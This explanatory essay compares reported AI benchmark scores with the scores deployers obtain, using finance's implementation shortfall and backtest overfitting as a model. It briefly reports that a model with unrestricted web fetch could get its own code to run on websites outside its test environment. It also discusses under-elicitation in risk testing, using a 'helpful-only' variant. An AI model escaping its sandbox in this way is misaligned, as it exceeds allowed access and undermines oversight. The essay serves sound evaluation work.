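# The gap between reported AI scores and what deployers can obtain

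## How an AI score is produced and who tries to reproduce it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI developers run their models on benchmarks and publish the results, mostly as percentages, when they release a new model. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a model in its own work or product, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or by running a downloaded copy. Deployers who run the same benchmarks themselves often get different scores.

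A model's test result depends partly on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and partly on the elicitation conditions: the prompt, the software around the model, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the settings of the servers that run it. The reported score is the published result under the reporter's conditions, and the obtained score is the result a deployer gets under its own. The shortfall is the reported score minus the obtained score, so it is negative when the deployer does better than the published figure.

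### From a question to a percentage

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, meant to be hard even for specialists and slow to look up. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical document that the AI company Anthropic released with the model in September, has enough detail to follow one of these questions through the evaluation.

The tester first puts the question in a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do and how to set out its answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, compared four public code libraries for testing models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries used four different wordings of the instruction and three default temperatures. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and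 temperature for one open model, gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone can produce with only 198 questions.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much they write. Anthropic used the top setting, "max". More effort usually costs more and improves results, but on FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher settings it sometimes made small edits outside the task's scope, which the benchmark's rules count as failures.

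A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it acts or stops. In Anthropic's HLE run with tools, the model could search the web, run code and fetch pages, but only from addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic added that restriction after finding that a model that could fetch any address could get its own code to run on websites outside the test environment.

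A scaffold also limits the number of attempts and tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model may use on a task, which is called the sampling budget. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic capped the tokens at 1 million and did not allow compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary page, reports that Anthropic's run with tools for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, allowed 3 million tokens with regular compaction. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and the earlier model scored 64.7% on the same benchmark, but the budgets differed too much for anyone to treat the 0.3-point difference as a measure of progress.

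A person or a program must then grade the answer. For HLE, the grader was another model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark, had Claude Opus 5 read every transcript for signs that the model had found the answers online, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Coding benchmarks usually run the model's program against a set of tests instead. Evaluators must also decide how to handle technical failures. In a comparison of companies that host open models, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, whereas it normally resolves such errors before reporting its public results. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

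The last step is an average. Give each attempt a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N questions and K attempts at each,

score = (sum of all the marks) / (N × K).

Anthropic's standard was five attempts per question, so the HLE figure for Fable 5.1 rests on 2,500 × 5 = 12,500 graded attempts, of which about 8,125 were correct. A tester who instead counted a question as solved when any of the five attempts succeeded (pass@k, with k = 5) would publish a higher number from the same transcripts. Repeating attempts does not make up for a small question set. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, and Anthropic put the standard error of its scores there at 3.5 to 4.5 points even after ten or more attempts per task. For any given model, two-thirds of the tasks had a success rate of either at least 80% or at most 20%, so most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the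 set.

### The 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic launched the next version on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Fable 5.2 at 74.2% on HLE with tools.

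In the notes under the table, Anthropic states that, unless marked otherwise in the table, each model ran at its highest available effort and Anthropic's own models ran with safeguards on. It refers readers to the system card for methodology. The table below compares what readers can learn from the product page about the 74.2% score with the conditions Anthropic documented for the 65.0% score two months earlier.

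| Condition | Fable 5.2, product page | Fable 5.1, system card |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Highest available | Max |
| Safeguards | On | On |
| Tools | "With tools", no list | Web search, restricted web fetch, code execution, tool calls from code |
| Token limit | Not on the page | 1 million, no compaction |
| Attempts per question | Not on the page | Five |
| Sampling settings | Not on the page | Defaults |
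| Grader | Not on the page | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Protection against looked-up answers | Not on the page | Blocklist and transcript review |

The product page also omits the prompt and the treatment of questions that trigger the safeguards. Anthropic explains further down that a less capable Opus model answers many biology and cybersecurity queries in place of Fable. HLE covers dozens of subjects, so if the safeguards were on during the test, some of the answers behind the 74.2% may have come from Opus.

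Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% in its own system card and 65.6% in the November table. The difference is 15 questions out of 2,500. A fresh run or a changed setting could account for it, but the page has no explanation.

Two weeks before the launch, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. The new version replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. The model, the question set and the tester all differ from those behind Fable 5.2's 74.2%, so the 6.2-point gap doesn't measure how much better Fable 5.2 is or how much independent testing lowers a company's reported scores.

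Anthropic's own table lists Opus 5.5 at 67.7% on the full HLE with tools. This is not a successful replication of the 68% figure, although the two are very close. Refining a question set can make it easier (by dropping faulty questions that no model could get right) or harder, and the tester's prompt, tools and grader can also raise or lower the score. Differences of several points may have cancelled out. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's methodology page, includes its testing parameters and prompts, including the prompt for the model that checks HLE answers. An outsider could therefore at least attempt a controlled comparison by testing one model on one question set and changing a single condition at a time.

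When testers work under the same conditions, their scores can agree closely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5. The public leaderboard listed 51.8% and 44.5%, from runs with the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code. The differences of 0.5 and 2.5 points are both within the noise. Epoch AI likewise found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs. There is therefore little reason to think that published scores are made up. Problems arise when a reader's conditions differ from the tester's, and how much that matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

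### Buyers, researchers and risk assessors

A buyer wants to know what it will get on its own tasks at a price it is willing to pay, and it will often not use the highest available effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, passes on Anthropic's advice to developers to run most tasks on Opus 5.5 at medium effort and keep Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. A company that follows this advice runs most of its tasks on a different model and at a different setting from those that produced the 74.2%.

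Buyers also tend to need the same job done correctly every time, and an average over attempts can hide failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family of four related questions. The buyer's tasks may also be unlike anything in the benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index.

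A researcher can still compare models if every score is too high or too low by the same amount, but uneven test conditions make the comparison unreliable. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it generally took other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and ran some of the tests itself. If it did the same in November, the 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the HLE row may come from a different set-up than the 74.2% beside it. According to a footnote, each company's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark in that table, come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models.

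Refusals cause the same difficulty even when one tester runs everything. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, standing in whenever the safeguards flagged a message, which happened in about 8% of tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted the stand-in's answers, and dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures. Both rules are defensible, and which one fits a deployer depends on whether it has switched the stand-in on.

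A risk assessor, who might work for the developer, a government or an outside evaluator, wants to know what anyone could get out of the model, including a malicious user with a good scaffold and plenty of money. To avoid under-elicitation, which means testing a model under conditions too weak to show what it can do, assessors remove restrictions that ordinary customers face. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. To test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Ordinary customers cannot buy that variant, so its score does not predict what they would obtain.

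The gap between reported and obtained scores can mislead buyers and risk assessors in opposite directions. A buyer that can't reach the reported score pays for work it doesn't get. For a risk assessor, a score that is too low is the more serious error, because a model may pass as harmless when someone with a better set-up could do real damage with it. Both errors are possible with the same weights on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Each figure has a standard error of up to 2 points, so some of the difference may be noise. If the scores are accurate, a Fable customer who plans around 60.9% expects about five points too much, and an assessor who relies on 55.8% underestimates the model by the same amount.

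Finance is a useful comparison because investors have long had to explain why a real portfolio earns less than the paper portfolio it tries to follow. They split the difference into parts and measure each one. They have also studied how much of the best strategy's lead is due to luck when many strategies are tested on past data. The same question arises when an AI developer tries many test set-ups and publishes the best result.

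## Implementation shortfall in finance and its counterpart for AI scores

A paper portfolio is an imaginary set of investments. It contains everything an investor decided to hold, bought at the moment of the decision, halfway between the lowest price sellers were asking and the highest price buyers were bidding, with no commissions or taxes. Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, credits Jack Treynor with first suggesting, in 1981, that investors measure their trading costs by the difference between this portfolio and the real one. Perold (1988) named this difference the implementation shortfall, in *The Implementation Shortfall*.

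*What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* (Treynor, 1981) argues that investors lose far more to the people they trade with than to commissions and taxes. Those people have reasons to trade, and someone in a hurry to sell may have bad news about the company that the buyer hasn't heard. If informed investors sell when the news is bad and hold back when it is good, the real portfolio ends up with the losers but misses some of the winners in the paper portfolio. Comparing the two portfolios captures this loss, which doesn't appear on any bill.

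### Perold's identity

Suppose an investor decides to buy N shares when the price is p₀. The trader manages to buy only n of them, at an average price p, and pays fees f. At the end of the period the price is p₁. Then

paper profit = N(p₁ − p₀)

real profit = n(p₁ − p) − f

and subtracting the second from the first gives

shortfall = [n(p − p₀) + f] + (N − n)(p₁ − p₀).

The bracketed part is the execution cost, which comes from trades made at worse prices than those used for the paper portfolio. The rest is the opportunity cost of trades not made. Dividing everything by the money invested turns profits into returns.

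Hasbrouck's lecture slides *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)* (2018) give two small examples of implementation shortfall. In the first, a trader follows a rule of buying a stock after it has closed higher two days in a row and selling after two falls. At past closing prices, the trader would buy at $22 and sell at $24, for a profit of $2. But the trader learns the closing price only after the market has closed, too late to trade at it. In practice the trader buys at $22.10, sells at $23.80 and makes $1.70, so the execution cost is 30 cents. In the second example, an investor offers to buy a share for no more than $95.00. Nobody sells at that price, and the stock ends the day at $100. The investor has no execution cost but is $5 worse off than on paper.

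Opportunity cost is easy to leave out. Hasbrouck imagines a hedge fund that sends 100 orders to buy at whatever price is available and 100 "limit orders" to buy only at the current bid. The orders at any price all go through and cost 5 cents a share more than the midpoint. The limit orders that go through cost 5 cents a share less than the midpoint, so the fund decides to use more of them, but this comparison doesn't count the limit orders that never went through. Hasbrouck accounts for these by assuming that the fund buys those shares at the day's closing price. If the midpoint is $50.10, a limit order at $50 then saves 10 cents a share if it goes through and costs an extra $1.90 a share if it doesn't and the stock closes at $52.

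### Who can earn the paper return

The best-known case is Value Line, an American firm that recommends stocks in a newsletter and also runs a fund. Leinweber reports that from 1979 to 1991, the paper portfolio of its recommendations returned 26.2% a year, while the real fund returned 16.1%. Over twelve years, $100 grows to about $1,630 at the first rate and $600 at the second. The fund made the trades the newsletter recommended, but slightly after publication to avoid trading ahead of subscribers. Leinweber attributes the gap to the cost of implementation. Some of it may have come from subscribers pushing prices up before the fund bought, but two annual returns are not enough to separate that from commissions or the fund's own effect on prices.

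Greenbackd's *Walking the talk* (2010) quotes the finance professor Aswath Damodaran as saying that Value Line used the hypothetical fund in its graphs. The graphs therefore showed the paper return rather than the return investors in the actual fund received.

Other investors can't tell from a ten-point gap at one fund how much they would lose. Researchers have argued for decades about three strategies in particular. "Value" means buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value, "size" means buying small companies, and "momentum" means buying shares that have recently risen. The academic versions also sell the opposite kind of share short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Momentum needs the most trading because the recent winners keep changing.

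Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2015) had records of more than $1 trillion of trades by one large asset manager. Such records can make trading look cheaper than it is, because traders buy more when trading is cheap. This manager set its targets with a model that did not account for market conditions, which removes much of that problem. Frazzini and colleagues concluded that all three strategies were workable with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars invested. Patton and Weller (2018), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, asked whether more typical investors could do the same.

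Patton and Weller had no trading records. They worked backwards from the monthly returns of 4,267 American mutual funds between 1970 and 2016. First they estimated each fund's exposure to each strategy, meaning how far its return tends to move when the strategy's paper return moves by one point. They did the same for 100 portfolios of stocks that exist only on paper, and for a larger set of 269. Then, for every month, they estimated how much extra return came with one unit of exposure, separately for the paper portfolios (λ_paper) and for the funds (λ_fund). The cost of implementing a strategy is the average difference:

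implementation cost = average over all months of (λ_paper − λ_fund).

If funds could follow momentum at no cost, a fund and a paper portfolio that each had an exposure of 1 would earn the same extra return. Patton and Weller used fund returns before management fees, so the difference they measured doesn't include those fees.

On paper, momentum earned almost 9% a year per unit of exposure, but the funds earned 1.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated annual cost was 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points for momentum, 2.6 to 4.1 for value, and roughly zero for size and for holding the market. These figures are from Patton and Weller's November 2018 draft. Their March 2018 draft counted 7,331 funds and gave a much wider range for momentum, 2.2 to 8.3 points, but reached the same conclusion. They regard their estimates as lower bounds because the funds that are good at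 a strategy tend to use it most.

About half of the momentum cost came from the funds' inability to sell short. About another percentage point came from very small companies, whose shares are hard for a fund to buy in quantity. So a good part of the loss had little to do with overpaying for trades. *Implementation Efficiency* (Grinold, 2005) likewise counts both constraints and transaction costs, and measures them against an ideal portfolio that has neither.

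A study of one skilled firm and a study of the average fund can both be right, because differences between investors explain some of the disagreement. When Patton and Weller split the funds by size, the smallest earned 5 to 6 points a year more from each unit of momentum exposure than the largest. Funds whose returns followed the academic strategies most closely earned 4.6% from momentum, three times the typical figure and about half the paper return.

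The result from Frazzini and colleagues is harder to explain, however, because the manager they studied was very large and the largest mutual funds did worst. Patton and Weller suggest that the firm was exceptional, or that managers outside the mutual fund industry face different costs. The returns they tabulate from the earlier study are also less encouraging than its conclusion. Momentum returned 2.3% a year before trading costs and −0.8% after them. That cost of about three points is less than half of Patton and Weller's estimate and would leave most of a 9% paper return, but it wiped out the gain in that sample.

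More recent work is consistent with the mutual fund evidence. Johansson, Sabbatucci and Tamoni (2025), in *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors*, rebuilt the standard strategies from funds that people can buy. Their versions returned 2 to 4 percentage points a year less than the theoretical strategies, and neither small investors nor institutions could track the originals effectively. This evidence makes it unlikely that anyone will find a standard discount to apply to published AI scores, since even for a strategy as well studied as momentum, the cost depends on who is trading.

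### The shortfall of an AI score

Write S(C, T) for the score that a model gets under elicitation conditions C on a set of tasks T. In this notation, the shortfall is

S(reported conditions, reported tasks) − S(deployer's conditions, deployer's tasks).

The conditions behind a reported score and a deployer's own score can all differ at once, so the deployer can't tell from the total gap what to fix. To find out, it can start from the reporter's conditions, replace them one at a time with its own, and record the score after each change.

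| Step | What changes | Rough counterpart in investing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A fresh run under the same conditions, ideally on new questions of the same kind, replaces the published figure | A strategy chosen because it did best on past data |
| Budget | The deployer's limits on attempts, tokens and effort replace the reporter's | The amount of trading an investor can afford |
| Scaffold | The deployer's prompt, tools and control software replace the reporter's | The trading desk and its methods |
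| Model served | The version and safeguards that the deployer actually gets replace those in the test | A substitute for a share that the investor cannot buy |
| Task mix | The deployer's own work replaces the benchmark | A market unlike the one in the historical data |

Call the published score S₀ and the scores after the five changes S₁ to S₅. Then

S₀ − S₅ = (S₀ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₃) + (S₃ − S₄) + (S₄ − S₅).

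The intermediate scores cancel, so the contributions always add up to the whole shortfall.

Perold's identity takes the paper return as given, but selection inflates the paper returns of many published strategies. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019), a study of trading costs, points out that researchers typically discover a profitable pattern at the end of the period in which they measured it, so investors could hardly have earned those returns. The study therefore measures returns after publication, net of trading costs, and finds that they are tiny. Short-selling costs of 0.1 to 0.2 points a month would probably eliminate what is left. Likewise, an AI developer that tries many set-ups and publishes the best score should expect a somewhat lower score on a fresh run, even if nothing else changes.

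The size of the other steps depends on the order in which the deployer takes them. Suppose the deployer's scaffold stops the model after ten actions, so a big token budget is of little use in it. Cutting the budget may lower the score by many points if the deployer is still using the reporter's scaffold, and by none if it has already switched to its own. Hasbrouck gives a similar example from trading. A fund makes 31 cents a share on a stock that a manager picked and a trader bought and sold. Measured against the previous day's closing prices, the manager lost 5 cents and the trader made 36. Measured against the opening prices, the manager lost 70 cents and the trader made $1.01. The trades and the total profit are the same, but the split depends on the reference prices. A deployer comparing several models should therefore use the same order of steps for each, and should not treat "the scaffold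 lowers our score by six points" as a fact about the scaffold alone.

A deployer can measure the first four steps on a public benchmark because they need only tasks like the reporter's. The task-mix step requires the deployer's own tasks and a way to grade them. It is also the hardest step to interpret, because a company with easy work will get a negative number even if it has done nothing well.

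Perold's distinction between execution and opportunity cost cuts across the steps. Take a single set of tasks, and let q be the share that the deployer's system never finishes because the model refuses, the run times out or the cost goes over a limit. On the tasks that it does finish, let the success rate be r₁ under the reporter's conditions and d under the deployer's. On the unfinished ones, let the reporter's success rate be r₂. If unfinished tasks count as failures,

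shortfall = (1 − q)(r₁ − d) + q × r₂.

The first term is the execution cost, which is worse results on tasks that were run to the end. The second is the opportunity cost of tasks that were not finished. A deployer that looks only at d makes the hedge fund's mistake with limit orders, and d will probably make the system look better than it is, because the tasks that time out tend to be long and difficult.

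A fallback model works much like Hasbrouck's assumed purchase at the closing price. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, an older model handled flagged messages, so those tasks still got done, though perhaps less well. Any loss in performance on them was an execution cost. For a customer without the fallback, the same tasks count toward the second term, opportunity cost.

Constraints can matter as much for AI deployers as they do for mutual funds that can't sell short. If a bank's security rules forbid web access, no number of extra tokens will make up for the web searches in the run that produced the reported score, and the bank should know this before it pays for a larger token budget.

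### Where the analogy breaks down

In finance, a shortfall can be negative, but mostly on individual trades. Hu, in *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* (2004), analysed $544.5 billion of trades by 322 institutions in the last quarter of 2001. The median cost, measured against the previous day's closing price and excluding commissions, was close to zero, and there were large gains as well as large losses. Market movement between the decision and the trade explained 90% of the variation in measured costs on its own, while the trader's price relative to the average price during the trading period explained under 6%. AI evaluators have the same problem, because the result of a single run on a few dozen tasks may reflect luck more than the scaffold.

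Averaged over many trades, implementation shortfall is usually a positive cost, because the paper portfolio is assumed to trade for free. A reported AI score, by contrast, is the result of one set-up, and someone else may have a better one. On FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, so a customer using that setting could beat a score reported at maximum effort and pay less. Deployers can also beat the reported score by allowing more attempts or building better tools. This benefits buyers but is a problem for risk assessors, because the reported score then understates what the model can do.

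Large purchases also push prices up, and a strategy earns less as more money follows it. Patton and Weller found that costs rose when money flowed into the fund industry, which cancelled out the savings from narrower bid-ask spreads since 1970. By contrast, a customer's queries don't alter a model's weights. Heavy demand can slow a shared service, but a thousand companies can use the same prompt without making it any worse for each other. Adoption by competitors may reduce the profit from using the model without lowering its score.

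The last difference, and the most useful for measuring an AI shortfall, is that an AI evaluator can often rerun the test with the same model and tasks but a different token limit, and repeat it until the noise is small enough. In finance, Leinweber notes that the true cost of a trade is the price paid minus the price that would have held if the investor had not traded, and nobody can observe the second price. Implementation shortfall is a substitute for that true cost. The unobservable price is also why Patton and Weller needed 47 years of returns and two rounds of regressions to estimate what momentum costs.

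Rerunning the test is possible only while the model is still available and if whoever reported the score has disclosed the settings used. Even then, a rerun on the same questions will not show whether the developer chose a set-up because it happened to suit those questions. To detect that, an outsider needs new questions or a record of everything the developer tried.

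## How trying many configurations inflates the best score

Before anyone invests in a trading strategy, an analyst usually runs a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data. Backtests are easy to run, so analysts run many and keep the strategy with the best result. Each configuration they score is a trial, whether or not they publish the score. Past returns are noisy, so the best result is probably due partly to luck. Selection inflation is the part of a best score that comes from picking the highest of several noisy trials, and a backtest with a lot of selection inflation is overfit.

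### The best of N worthless strategies

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates the inflation for the simplest case, in which none of the strategies is any good. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Analysts normally state this ratio per year.

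A Sharpe ratio estimated from past data has a random error. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the estimate from y years of data is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√y. With one year of data, about one in six such strategies will have an estimated ratio above 1.

Now suppose an analyst tests N worthless strategies on one year of data, and their errors are independent. On average, the best of them will have a Sharpe ratio of about

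E[max_N] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e)).

Here γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, e ≈ 2.718, and Z⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q.

To derive this, start with the chance that all N results are below some level x, which is Z(x) multiplied by itself N times. For large N, that is close to a Gumbel distribution,

exp(−exp(−(x − α)/β)), with α = Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and β = Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e)) − α.

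On average, one result in N exceeds α. The mean of the Gumbel distribution is a little higher, α + γβ, because the best result is sometimes far above α. Substituting the values of α and β into α + γβ gives the formula.

With ten strategies, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 1.28 and 1.79, so the expected best is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 ≈ 1.57. The exact figure is 1.54, because the approximation is meant for large N. An analyst who tries ten worthless strategies should therefore expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 but to earn nothing extra in future.

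E[max] is also at most √(2 ln N). For any positive t, the average of e^(t × max) is at least e^(t E[max]) and at most the sum of the averages of e^(t × result) over the N results, which is N e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), which gives the bound. For ten trials, it is 2.15. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds when the trials are correlated.

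The expected best score grows slowly with the number of trials. It is 1.57 for ten trials and 3.26 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many trials only about doubles it. Much of the inflation comes from the early trials, and even a simple strategy can produce it. Seven settings with two options each make 128 combinations, with an expected best above 2.6.

*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, by Bailey, Ger and colleagues, demonstrates the effect with a program that searches random prices for a profitable monthly trading rule. Over 400 runs, the Sharpe ratios of the best rules centred on 0.9 for the prices used in the search and on zero for fresh random prices.

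### How much data a search needs

More data makes the noise smaller. With y years instead of one, the expected best Sharpe ratio is E[max_N]/√y. Bailey and colleagues solve this for the number of years at which the best of N worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of s:

minimum backtest length ≈ (E[max_N]/s)² < 2 ln N / s².

For s = 1, five years of data are enough for 45 independent trials, since E[max₄₅] is about 2.24 and 2.24² is about 5. Two years are enough for only seven. The simpler bound on the right is stricter and requires 7.6 years for 45 trials.

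Under Bailey and colleagues' formula, the best of 45 configurations tested on five years of data has an average Sharpe ratio of 1 and about a 44% chance of exceeding 1. This doesn't support their claim that an analyst who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. They also point out that a backtest longer than the minimum length they calculate can still be overfit.

Counting the trials is harder than it sounds. In another example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best combination of four settings: the day of the month to trade, the holding period, the point at which to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

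For 8,800 independent trials over four years, the formula gives an expected best of 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which is about what the formula gives for 100 trials. One run can't establish the number of independent trials, but many of the rules differ by only a day or two and make nearly the same trades, so the search had far fewer than 8,800. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of results. This requires the results of every trial, and they say published backtests almost never include even the number of trials.

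### A test that uses every trial

An analyst who has kept all the results can check for overfitting without assuming that the trials are independent. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proposed a procedure for this in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*.

1. Make a table with one row for each period, such as a day, and one column for each trial. Each cell holds that trial's profit or loss in that period.
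2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, for example 16.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, calculate every trial's Sharpe ratio on the chosen half and note the winner.
5. Rank all the trials on the other half of the data and find the winner's place.
6. Count how often the winner falls below the median on the other half. That share of the splits is the probability of backtest overfitting.

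If the search found a real pattern, the best configuration in one half of the data should usually do well in the other half. For the best trading rule on random prices, the probability of overfitting was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then made a second series with a real pattern by raising returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from random prices, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%.

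The probability falls as the amount of data grows and as the best strategy improves. In simulations with 99 worthless strategies and one with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, it was between 70% and 80% with 1,000 days of data and between 40% and 50% with 2,000. When the good strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 2, the probability was between 10% and 20% even with 1,000 days.

If all the trials are equally good and the two halves are unrelated, the winner in one half is as likely to land above the median as below it in the other, so the average result is 50%. Bailey and colleagues got nearly 100% in one simulation of worthless strategies, but they had adjusted each strategy's returns so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly zero. Any strategy ahead in one half therefore had to be behind in the other. Real returns can also reverse like this, which makes picking the past winner worse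 than picking at random, but noise alone doesn't cause such reversals.

A high probability of overfitting doesn't prove that the strategies are bad. If they are all about equally excellent, the winner in one half of the data is still a matter of luck. The result also depends on which trials the table includes. Leaving out failed trials makes overfitting look less likely than it is, and so does adding hopeless ones that the winner will always beat. The test also can't detect a backtest that is wrong for every strategy, for instance because it assumes unrealistically low trading costs.

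The more familiar check is to hold back part of the data and test the chosen strategy on it. Bailey and colleagues object that researchers often know what markets did in the held-back period, that short records leave too little data for either part, and that the method ignores the number of trials. The last objection is weaker than the others, because if nobody has used the held-back data in any way, a single test on it gives a fair estimate no matter how many strategies the analyst tried before. The estimate is no longer fair if the analyst dislikes the result, changes the strategy and tests again, because the held-back data has then become part of the search.

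### The deflated Sharpe ratio

When the full table is not available, a summary of the search can still help. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrected the Sharpe ratio for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The first correction replaces zero, the usual hurdle, with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies should reach:

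hurdle = (standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials) × E[max_N].

With 100 independent trials and a standard deviation of 0.5, the hurdle is 0.5 × 2.53 ≈ 1.27. Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability, the estimated chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above the hurdle. It accounts for the length of the record and how often the returns contain extreme gains or losses.

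### What happened to real strategies

The formula describes imaginary strategies with no skill. To find out how much of a real strategy's backtest result was luck, researchers compare it with the strategy's later performance.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that 80 academic studies had found to predict stock returns. For most of them, they built a hypothetical portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. These portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month in the periods covered by the original studies, 0.402% between the end of those periods and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Comparing each predictor's later returns with its returns in the original study period, McLean and Pontiff estimated declines of 26% between the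 end of that period and publication, and 58% after publication.

They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection and similar biases, because some traders probably knew of the findings before publication and had begun to reduce the profits by trading on them. They attribute at least the remaining 32 points to investors who learned from the research, an effect with no close counterpart in AI.

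Commercial products did much worse. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) studied 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. Their Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73% from the backtest to live trading. *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* (LeCompte) gives the median ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live.

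Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) gives more detail on the same study. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio. The 2008–09 financial crisis explains little of the decline, because the median fall in Sharpe ratio was still 62% when the researchers compared only the three years before and after each launch. The most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, since a strategy with more settings offers more combinations to try.

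Even these figures may understate the decline. According to *Risk.net*'s article *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, strategies that banks had withdrawn showed a 90% fall. But not all of the decline is selection inflation. A bank is likely to launch a product when that style of investing has recently done well, and returns may fall because the good period ends.

The number of trials is a better clue to how much selection itself inflates the best score. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 trading algorithms. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest predicted little about later performance, and the gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies that their creators had backtested more.

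Some researchers have concluded from such problems that most published findings about stock returns are false. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, disagree. They examined 153 predictors, or "factors", using data from 93 countries, and found that the majority replicate and also work on data outside the original samples. LeCompte, in *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability*, reports that the share was 84.9% in Jensen et al.'s January 2021 draft.

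Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the large number of published factors. A simple correction for multiple testing treats each one as another chance to find a pattern by luck, so every new factor makes the existing ones less convincing. Jensen and colleagues instead group the factors into 13 themes and estimate them together. With this approach, if twenty measures of whether a share is cheap all predict returns in many countries, each makes the others more believable.

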